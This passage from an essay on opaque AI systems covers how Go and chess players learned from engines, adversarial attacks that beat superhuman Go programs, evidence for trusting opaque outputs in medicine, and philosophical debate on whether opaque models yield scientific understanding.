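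The Go programs gave a win rate for each move but no reasons. Still, the timing suggests that players learned more from trying moves in a program than from watching one play. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a year before players got a program of their own, but the quality of professional moves stayed fairly stable until they got one in early 2017. It also describes a study of Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the comparison makes it less likely that an unrelated change in 2017 explains the gains. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise concluded that people seem to make better decisions after observing an AI's reasoning processes.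 The four grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught could only study fixed lines, whereas a professional with a Go program can try a different move and see how the win rate changes.

### Memory or judgment

Go professionals might have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched the program's first choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
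- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 percent of games had followed a sequence that nobody in the records had played, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They looked at the reply a player made just after the opponent first departed from the program's choices. These replies improved too, although a player who had learned only the program's own sequence would have had nothing to recite.

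Together, these tests show that professionals were not only reciting whole games, but they do not rule out every kind of memory. Go players learn many corner sequences by heart, and a familiar corner can appear on a board that is new as a whole. A player may also have prepared answers to an opponent's most likely deviations. And another program may have recommended a move that was not the first choice of KataGo, the program that scored the moves.

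Better judgment is the most plausible explanation for at least part of the gain. But judgment here means the ability to choose good moves, and Hills requires more than that for understanding. A professional may have developed a sound feel for positions and still, as Anand said of chess players, be unable to explain why a move is good.

### AlphaZero's ideas in grandmaster chess

Bilalić and colleagues expected a similar jump in chess when neural-network engines arrived. They analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. The best players improved gradually over these decades, but the new engines made no clear difference to the quality of their moves. The best juniors improved sharply around 1999, when home computers and the internet were spreading. That gain could have come from engines, game databases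 or online opponents.

Chess might differ from Go because the best chess players had been training with engines stronger than themselves since the mid-2000s, so neural networks were a smaller step for them. Another possible reason is that Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game, which top players know very well, while in Go the gains were largest early in the game. Leaving out ten moves may not have removed all the memorised ones, since masters often play the first 10 to 20 from memory, according to the technology site TechSpot.

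An average over millions of moves could also miss a change in style. Chess teachers traditionally told players to fight for the centre and regarded early moves by the rook's pawns, at the edges of the board, as slow and weakening. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games for their 2019 book *Game Changer* and found that it often restricted its opponents by advancing a rook's pawn. Anicker (2025) reports in *When machines take over* that grandmasters adopted the plan almost immediately.

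The idea is easy to explain. Suppose Black's king has castled to g8 and White's pawn has advanced from h2 to h6. The pawn guards g7, so the king cannot move there. If White's queen reaches g7, the king cannot capture it, and Black is checkmated unless another black piece can.

Sadler and Regan found this principle by reading games, without probing the network. It is short enough to remember and use, so it fits inside Michie's human window, and a reader can work out why it makes sense. But the principle does not include its exceptions, so a player who advances the pawn because AlphaZero did may have picked up only a habit. Knowing when the advance is a mistake shows some understanding.

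The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for evidence that top players had taken up such ideas. They conclude that at least Magnus Carlsen, who achieved the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero, and that others may have done so. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprints their abstract in his Marginal Revolution post *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), accepts that the ideas are new but thinks they improved play only slightly, and that players gained far more from finding good opponents online.

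Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Between July 2018 and October 2020 he went 125 games without losing, and he gave up material for long-term advantages more often than before. Bilalić and colleagues scored his moves and found that these years were among his best, but not quite as good as 2012 and 2013. AlphaZero seems to have changed his style more than his accuracy. He had to judge for himself, against strong opponents, when a sacrifice was worth the risk, which suggests he was doing more than imitating AlphaZero, though the scores alone can't establish that.

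### Help at the press of a button

In all these cases, players trained with an engine and then competed without one. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested what happens when learners can ask for the answer during training. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes their experiment, in which they randomly assigned more than 200 chess club members to two groups and had them train for 12 weeks on a specially built app.

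Both groups played against an engine set to their level, and at critical moments the app alerted them that there was a best move to find. If a student missed it, the app revealed the move and explained why it mattered. One group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. *Research platform overview*, on Poulidis's website, shows that this button also gave the idea behind the move and a likely continuation.

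Students without the button improved by 64 percent and those with it by 30 percent. The second group used the button sparingly at first but pressed it every three or four moves by the end. The gap remained when the researchers retested the students weeks after the training. Many students knew that the button was bad for them. One said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on".

Glessmer (2026), in a blog post about the experiment, adds that students with the button played 24 percent fewer training games. That could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, the drop would have reduced the gain from 64 percent to about 49 percent, not to 30. More motivated students lost less from having the button, but stronger players did not.

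The button did harm even though both groups received explanations. The groups differed in whether students had to look for the move before they saw the answer. This fits Hills' view of understanding as a set of abilities, since abilities take practice. In the app's quizzes, students compared positions and answered questions about chess. These quizzes come closer to testing understanding than a count of good moves does, but students didn't have to explain a new position, which would be a better test.

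The experiment doesn't show that engines make players worse. Both groups improved more than club members who had not used the app, although those members were not randomly assigned and may have been less keen. The experiment also had no group that trained on the app without any tips, which might have done better or worse than the students who received only the alerts.

Experiments outside chess suggest the same. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on mathematics and reading, with 1,222 participants, in which people did worse on their own after using AI help. The drop in performance is hard to separate from the drop in persistence, because people who suddenly lose AI help may stop trying even if they have lost no ability. These experiments are also weaker evidence about lasting skill than results from 12 weeks of chess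 training.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with optional AI help in the second. Once the help was gone, those who had used it solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to use the help, and those who found the puzzles hard may have used it more often. People's scores with AI help also overestimated how well they would do alone.

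*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same chess players in ordinary tournaments, engine tournaments and "centaur" tournaments, where a person and an engine play as a team. It concludes that AI makes people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete. A player's results with an engine are therefore a poor guide to what the player knows about chess.

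### Who is believed

Engines have also changed whose opinion of a move counts. Anicker studied transcripts of 271 hours of commentary, about 2.2 million words, from 11 world championship and qualifying tournaments between 2013 and 2024. He searched them for words such as "engine" and "human" and then interpreted the passages where they appeared.

In 2013 the official commentators worked without engines to give viewers a human opinion. But anyone at home with an engine could see when a grandmaster in the studio was wrong. The 2014 world championship introduced a compromise that became standard. A bar beside the board shows commentators which side the engine rates ahead and by how much, but they do not see the moves it recommends. They now usually start from the bar, and when their own assessment differs from it, they quickly withdraw or qualify what they have said.

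Anicker argues that engines have become the only authority on whether a move is objectively good. Chess once had rival schools with different principles, but players now measure their "accuracy" by how closely they follow an engine. When commentators praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they may call it good "practically speaking" (24 times in the transcripts) or "from a human point of view" (five times). These numbers are small for 2.2 million words, so the argument depends more on Anicker's reading of particular passages than on the counts.

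Anicker links the engines' full authority to the arrival of deep learning, but the evaluation bar appeared three years before AlphaZero, when Stockfish still evaluated positions by adding up features that programmers had named. Commentators deferred to an engine whose evaluation people could read, so opacity can't be the whole reason for their deference. The engine's strength was probably enough to explain it. People still hoped to judge quiet positions and long-term plans better than engines did, and neural networks later ended that last hope.

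Like the alerts in the chess-club experiment, the bar shows that something important has happened but not what. A good commentator then has to look for the reason, and viewers may learn from the search, but a commentator can also just announce that a move was a mistake. According to Anicker, some popular presenters are not especially strong players but use engine analysis to tell a dramatic story. The transcripts show whom people believe, but not how much the commentators or viewers understand.

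They do contain direct testimony about understanding. During the 2024 world championship, a commentator called the gap between the computer preparation that players memorise and what they understand "terrible". Anicker notes that players often go wrong soon after an opponent leaves the line they have memorised. Some grandmasters therefore choose slightly inferior moves to take opponents out of their preparation. Anicker thinks this may also explain why Bilalić and colleagues found that elite players had become less accurate by 2021. If so, a sensible decision would lower a player's score when accuracy is measured by agreement with the engine.

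### Thinking first

A player can use an engine to memorise lines or to find out why an idea fails. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied how 52,000 people on a large online chess platform used engine feedback. The players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later performance, but feedback on successes made it worse.

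People who ask for feedback differ from those who don't, which makes such results hard to interpret. Riedl and Bogert found that stronger players ask more often, so in a simple comparison, skill these players already had would look like an effect of the engine. In the logic puzzles, self-selection could instead have made the help look more harmful than it was. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a later version of the chess study, is mainly about this self-selection.

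In the chess-club experiment, the researchers chose at random who got the button, so selection cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Selection is also less of a problem in the Go studies, which followed the same professionals before and after the programs arrived, though without a proper control group. The evidence that training with engines can improve people's play is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that help on demand can hold learners back is good for this one kind of chess training but more tentative elsewhere.

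Training with an engine seems most likely to build understanding when players choose a move before seeing the engine's, compare the two, change the position to find out what made the difference, and then test the lesson in a game without help. Players who memorise a line, or consult the engine at the first difficulty, skip the effort of looking for a reason. But no study has compared these habits by testing understanding directly. Researchers could teach the rook's-pawn advance both ways and then see which players can tell when it fails.

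## When is it reasonable to rely on outputs that nobody can inspect?

Many people consult a chess engine only to learn whether a move is good, and they accept the answer without following how the engine reached it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that scientists can reasonably treat computer simulations in much the same way. On this view, called computational reliabilism, people may believe a computer's output if the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can survey its steps.

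### Reliability without inspection

The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if its source tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek replace the espresso machine with a computer simulation $m$. If a person $S$ believes a claim $p$ because of $m$'s results, then

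$$m \text{ is reliable} \implies S \text{ is justified in believing } p.$$

This condition doesn't refer to the steps inside $m$. Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific computations are essentially opaque, because nobody could check every step. If justification required such a check, scientists could not justifiably believe the result of any large simulation. Evidence of reliability therefore has to come from outside the computation, and they list four sources.

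- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build different models and see whether they agree. One team simulated an epidemic in Italy with a model of individual people and again with a model of populations linked by travel.
- **Past implementations.** A method that has worked well in earlier programs earns some confidence, and one that has failed loses it.
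- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this the weakest source, because experts can have idiosyncratic opinions.

An unreliable test could make a bad simulation look good, so Durán and Formanek also ask scientists to give reasons for trusting each source of evidence. Goldman's theory does not require such reasons. Asking for them starts a chain of justifications, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where it ends.

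*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. It sorts the indicators of reliability, none of which is decisive on its own, into three types: technical performance, such as accuracy on new data; the program's fit with established scientific concepts and knowledge; and scrutiny by other people through debate, testing and replication.

Durán uses a network from 2016 to explain why accuracy is not enough. Two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built it to sort about 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. But criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and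 no accepted theory connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. The network might have picked up differences in how the photos were taken, though Wu and Zhang tried to control for this. Durán concludes that the score is no reason to believe that any particular person is a criminal.

Anyone who knows what the labels mean and where they came from can make this criticism without inspecting the network. The problem largely doesn't arise for chess engines, because the rules define a win, so a program that wins games is good at what players care about.

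### Can anyone know when it will fail?

Even a reliable process sometimes fails, and its users need to know when. A program that is right 99 percent of the time might make its mistakes at random, or it might get every case of some rare type wrong. Duede (2022) argues that scientists cannot justify relying on a deep learning model by pointing to its past success or to that of deep learning in general.

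Inspection sometimes reveals failures in advance. For instance, anyone who reads Stockfish's rule of letting a player pass can see that it will fail in zugzwang, but no one can find such weaknesses by reading Leela's weights.

Durán replies that a system may be reliable in one setting but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated its success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise describes reliability as a "defeasible" reason for using an output, one that new evidence can override. On this view, people may rely on a system without a complete list of its failures, but they must stop when they learn that their case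 differs from those where it has been reliable.

Even a transparent system can fail in ways its users don't foresee. People wrote the software for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and it still gave patients massive overdoses, because the manufacturer had not tested it thoroughly and had provided no independent safety mechanism. It is therefore unreasonable to demand that users know every way a system can fail before they rely on it. But they still have to judge whether a new case resembles the ones in the tests, and opacity can make that harder.

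### What a track record supports

Suppose a system has handled $n$ independent cases without an error. If its true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, one can set this probability to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

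This is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A short perfect record therefore proves little. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program, ELF OpenGo, that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 Go professionals. By this calculation, it might still fail to win almost 14 percent of such games. The true bound is probably higher, because 20 games against four people are not fully independent. A single error in 1,000 cases raises the upper bound from 0.30 to about 0.47 percent.

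The bound on the error rate applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose a chess engine fails only in one rare type of position, which makes up one in 1,000 of the positions in ordinary games. A test on 1,000 random positions from those games has about a 37 percent chance of missing that type. The bound of 0.30 percent would still be correct for ordinary games, since the true error rate is 0.1 percent. But an opponent who knew how to reach that type of position could make the engine fail in every game.

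### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Something very similar happened in Go. Wang and colleagues trained programs called adversaries to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to the weights.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which found the encircling trick that Kahn mentions. KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group, and KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until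 the adversary can capture it.

Against KataGo without search, this adversary won all 1,048 games. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052. Even at 10 million positions per move, it won 72 percent. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. Its record over the 1,048 games puts a 95 percent upper bound of 0.29 percent on its failure rate against KataGo without search, but that bound does not apply to games against a club player.

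Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Such programs had much of the evidence that computational reliabilism requires, including victories over professionals and a training method that had succeeded in several games. The failure shows that this evidence was narrow. But researchers found the failure by external testing, without explaining the network, so the case supports the theory's emphasis on tests and also shows that tests need to include deliberate attacks.

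In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three ways to defend Go programs. The first, already in use by KataGo's developer, was to start a small share of training games from positions with encircled rings. The second was to run nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third was to build a professional-level program around a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

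Each kind of extra training worked well against the attacks it used, but new adversaries got past it. The transformer also lost to encirclement.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 | Encirclement | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement | 512 | 81% |
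| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack that won 81 percent of games needed less than 5 percent of the computation that went into the defended program.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring. The rings differed in size, position and contents, but Tseng and colleagues say these differences make the attack no harder for a person to answer. A novice who understands that a ring of stones can run out of space to live will probably recognise the danger in a ring of another shape. KataGo did not gain this ability from thousands of examples, and its record against the old rings poorly predicted how it would handle new ones.

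### Plaskett's puzzle

Chess engines can fail even when nobody is trying to trick them. In 1987 the grandmaster James Plaskett showed a puzzle by the composer Gijs van Breukelen to players at a tournament in Brussels, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White can force mate in about 15 moves, but has to give up a knight while already behind in material and then let Black capture a newly promoted queen. In the main line, Black promotes two pawns to knights instead of queens.

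In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) gave a corrected version of the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and a version of Leela from that time. Stockfish found the mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. Leela searched 60 million and did not find it. In engine tournaments, Stockfish typically searches about 1,084 times as many positions as Leela, so by that standard Leela had 34 times more computing power than Stockfish.

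Leela failed because it spent 92.4 percent of its search on a knight move that captures a pawn, and only 0.36 percent on the winning first move, a knight check. Its network had given the capture about twice the probability of the check. Once Maharaj and colleagues played the check for it, Leela found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same position. If Leela had kept giving the check 0.36 percent of its search, it would have needed about 1.5 billion positions in all.

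Stockfish was also wrong at first. In the original version of the puzzle, it rated Black 3.6 pawns ahead at a search depth of 30 and did not list the winning move among its top five. At a depth of 39, it rated White more than five pawns ahead. Someone who stopped both engines early would have seen them agree on a wrong assessment.

### Checking a chess move

Puzzles like this are rare, and players have several ways to check a move. They can let the engine search longer, as Maharaj and colleagues did with Stockfish, run another engine, or play the move and see what happens. If the engine reports a short forced mate, they can work through every defence by hand.

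A second engine helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first engine's. If each misjudges one position in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only one position in 10,000. If they always make the same mistakes, the second engine adds nothing. Stockfish's developers have trained its recent networks on Leela's evaluations, so the two engines may now share more errors than one would expect from their different search methods.

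Checking an engine by its results is slower, but it works unusually well in chess. A game ends within hours, the rules determine who won, and a mistake can at most lose the game. Developers can play tens of thousands of test games in a short time, as they did when they compared Stockfish's old and new evaluations. A player can therefore find out fairly easily whether relying on an opaque engine is a good policy.

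### A trial with 106,000 women

Medicine lacks most of these advantages. A doctor can't give the same patient two treatments and compare the results, and a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years. Testing one AI system properly took a trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned the women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

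| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first difference was statistically significant, though the intervals were wide (76.4 to 84.2 percent with AI and 68.9 to 78.3 percent without). The last difference was not significant, but Gommers and colleagues could conclude that AI support did not raise the rate of these later cancers by more than 20 percent, the margin they had set in advance.

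The sample included more than 100,000 women, but the detection rates depend only on those who had cancer, which the published figures imply was about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The figures also imply that screening found about 75 more cancers with AI, but that only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might have waited until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. So the higher detection rate is good news, but it doesn't show how many women benefited.

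The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its main result came out in January 2026. By then a newer version of the program was available. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. The change looks like an improvement, but the trial tested only version 1.7.

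A system's reliability also depends on where it is used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past cases from the British health service. The system detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. These figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the researchers followed patients for 39 months. When 12 sites ran the system on new cases, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the old cases that the researchers had to adjust the system's threshold. They could notice the difference because they kept checking the system's performance after the first test.

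### Accuracy or explanation

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views of when doctors may use an opaque system's output. On the Validation View, the system only needs to have passed the same kinds of tests as drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, doctors also need an explanation of why the system produced this output.

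Supporters of validation point out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. If an opaque system detects more cancers than an intelligible one, a general preference for intelligible systems leads to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends interpretable systems, reports that critics call this preference a "lethal prejudice".

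An explanation can also lead doctors to misuse a system. One network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They were, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who took asthma as a sign of low risk and sent these patients home would have endangered them. Defenders of transparency cite the case as a reason to look inside such systems. Defenders of validation reply that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that hospitals should use a system only for decisions it has been tested on. Both points seem right, but someone first had to notice that the prediction depended on intensive care, which is easier with a readable model.

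Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque advice undermines what doctors know. In their example, an AI system predicts that a patient's breast cancer will return. The prediction is true, and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. But such systems sometimes malfunction, the stakes are high, and the doctor has no way to check this output. They argue that the doctor's belief could therefore easily have been false. Since they hold that knowledge excludes this kind of luck, they conclude that the doctor doesn't know that the cancer will return.

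This argument may rule out too much. Laboratory equipment also malfunctions, and a doctor who reads a blood test usually can't check the result, yet most people would say that the doctor knows the patient's blood sugar. A defender could answer that laboratories test their equipment constantly and know how it fails. In that case, the problem is too little monitoring as well as opacity, and hospitals can improve the monitoring. Even if the doctor lacks knowledge, acting on the best available prediction may still be reasonable.

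The Swedish trial doesn't settle this dispute, because its radiologists could look at the suspicious areas themselves, and a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer. The doctor in the example has only a numerical prediction. The case for relying on validation alone is stronger for screening than for predictions like this.

Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough, but not when a doctor and patient make a decision together. In an example Holm takes from two other philosophers, an AI system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what the side effects are, but not why this treatment is likely to work better than a less drastic one. That reason may matter a great deal to her, for instance because it affects how much risk she would accept to avoid the operation. The system's accuracy alone can't determine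 what she should do, because the decision also depends on her values. *Critical Engagement* adds that doctors who can question a system's reasons, as they would a colleague's, can improve their own judgment.

Identifying the reasons that actually produced an output is difficult. Some programs colour the parts of a scan that affected the output most, but the colours don't show why those parts mattered, and doctors tend to assume that the program responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves. Other methods produce plausible reasons that had no effect on the output. Holm replies that simplified explanations can still help, much as the ideal gas law does, but admits that explanation methods have yet to meet that standard. Until they do, a doctor who insists on an explanation may get one that makes a wrong recommendation more convincing.

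### Must somebody understand the system?

Scientists also rely on plenty of work that they can't check, most of it by other scientists. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that this reliance requires trust between people who can answer for what they did. A biologist who uses a colleague's statistical analysis may not be able to follow it, but the colleague can take responsibility for it. An opaque AI system can't take responsibility for its results, and its developers can't fully do so on its behalf because they don't know everything relevant about how it reaches them. Koskinen concludes that the usual account of why scientists may depend on one another doesn't cover their dependence on AI.

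Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists rely on it although nobody fully understands what it learned. Ortmann argues that they need evidence that it is reliable for their purpose, and trustworthy people who tested it properly. They must still trust the testers, who can understand and answer for their tests without understanding the network. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people but denies that such trust requires full transparency.

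In chess, Ortmann's answer works well. Stockfish's developers can't explain why its network prefers one position to another, but they can take responsibility for the games in which they tested it. If they had miscounted the results or hidden losses, others could hold them responsible.

The Go programs fit Ortmann's account less well. People who had honestly tested one against professionals could have vouched for every game and still not known that an amateur could capture a ring of its stones. Ortmann can reply that they vouched only for play against professionals, and that anyone who relied on the program against other opponents went beyond the evidence. This reply requires testers to state the range of their tests and users to recognize when they are outside it, but hardly anyone would have expected a game against an amateur to fall outside that range.

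## Can scientists gain understanding from opaque models?

Good tests can show that AlphaFold2's protein structures are right, but biologists also want to know why a protein has the shape it does. To judge whether an opaque program can help with that, we need to distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the world. Ruth understood AlphaZero's bishop move without understanding AlphaZero's network. Susan checked every multiplication behind Leela's move and still couldn't say why the move was good.

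Ruth could test each reason by playing on from the position, because the rules of chess are complete and public. Scientists often don't know the rules that govern what they study, and finding them may be the purpose of the research.

### A model of segregation

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity does not in itself stop scientists from understanding the world through a model. She starts with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races and left some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if at least three match it. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of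 the other kind.

The model shows how segregation *could* arise from mild individual preferences, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It doesn't show that real cities became segregated this way. To show that, researchers need evidence that people have such preferences and move because of them. They found such evidence only many years later, and it was limited. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

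How the program works, by contrast, often makes no difference. Suppose a climate model computes 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). One program multiplies upwards from 1 and keeps a running total. Another turns 7! into 7 × 6!, then 6! into 6 × 5!, and so on. Both give 5,040, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the model uses.

### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three neural networks. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy, and much research connects appearance with melanoma, so there is little link uncertainty.

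Another network, deep patient, predicts disease from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions. It was more accurate than competing models, but had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests reveals little about who will become ill. Sullivan infers that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The network may point researchers to patterns worth studying, but its link to the causes of disease is uncertain.

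The last network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly picked out the gay man from a pair 91 percent of the time, and the gay woman 83 percent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features it used reflected grooming or how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other evidence counts against the theory.

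The three networks are about equally opaque, yet they seem to provide very different amounts of understanding. Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty makes the difference. The comparison does show that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because opacity barely varies among the three. Opacity could still limit how much understanding each network provides.

It is also unclear what the melanoma network helps anyone understand. A doctor can use it to explain why a mole needs a biopsy, but not why the cells turned cancerous.

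### Do scientists need to understand the model?

Beisbart and the philosopher Tim Räz reply to Sullivan that scientists can't explain much with a network they don't understand. They think the comparison with 7! fails. A climate scientist who ignores the code can still state in one line what it computes. Nobody can do this for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Even if the images are black and white and only 28 pixels square, there are $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$, and no one has a short rule for which ones show a 7. Schelling's rules, by contrast, are simple enough to reason with.

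Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) describes Sullivan's view as an analogy between machine-learning models and scientific toy models. The analogy seems weakest for how-possibly explanations. Schelling's board offers a possible cause of segregation. Deep Patient shows that it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, but as Räz and Beisbart point out, this is a fact about prediction. It doesn't offer even a possible cause of schizophrenia.

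Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that nobody fully understands why networks succeed. In one experiment, researchers shuffled the labels on training images at random, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "truck". The networks still learned the training set, which they could do only by memorising it. Yet similar networks trained on correct labels also do well on new images, which memorising can't explain. When Räz and Beisbart wrote, theorists had made progress but had no complete answer. Without that answer, a scientist may be unable to tell whether a network relies on the causes of a phenomenon or on something that accompanies them. In the pneumonia data, for example, asthma looked harmless because patients with asthma received intensive care.

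Sullivan could answer that this is also link uncertainty, since it concerns how the network relates to the world. Räz and Beisbart reply that the two problems can't be separated, because finding out which features a network uses is a way of understanding the network and also reduces link uncertainty. The face network supports their view, because its developers got evidence about the link by examining the network. They discovered how much it relied on make-up and hairstyles by using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected the output. These maps are a rough tool, since each one covers a single photograph and some methods produce similar maps even after researchers scramble the network's weights.

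Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, gives transparency a larger role. When inductive risk (the harm that could follow from accepting a false claim) is high, scientists need more outside evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon. They also need to check more carefully that the network really uses the patterns they extract from it. People have used theories that connect faces with character to justify racism and eugenics, so a new theory of this kind needs unusually good evidence, much more than a network that reads handwritten numbers does.

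Sullivan's argument is about when scientists can accept an explanation. If they have too little evidence to accept that a network's patterns hold in the world, they aren't entitled to claim that they understand the world through it, even if the patterns later turn out to be real. One could object that the harm from an error affects when people should act on an explanation, not whether it is correct, but the argument doesn't depend on harm affecting correctness.

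### What did the network learn?

Boge argues that when a network predicts something well, scientists may not know what it has learned, or may lack a concept for it. Simulations did not have this problem, since scientists write the equations themselves. With a network, they could make a discovery without being able to explain it.

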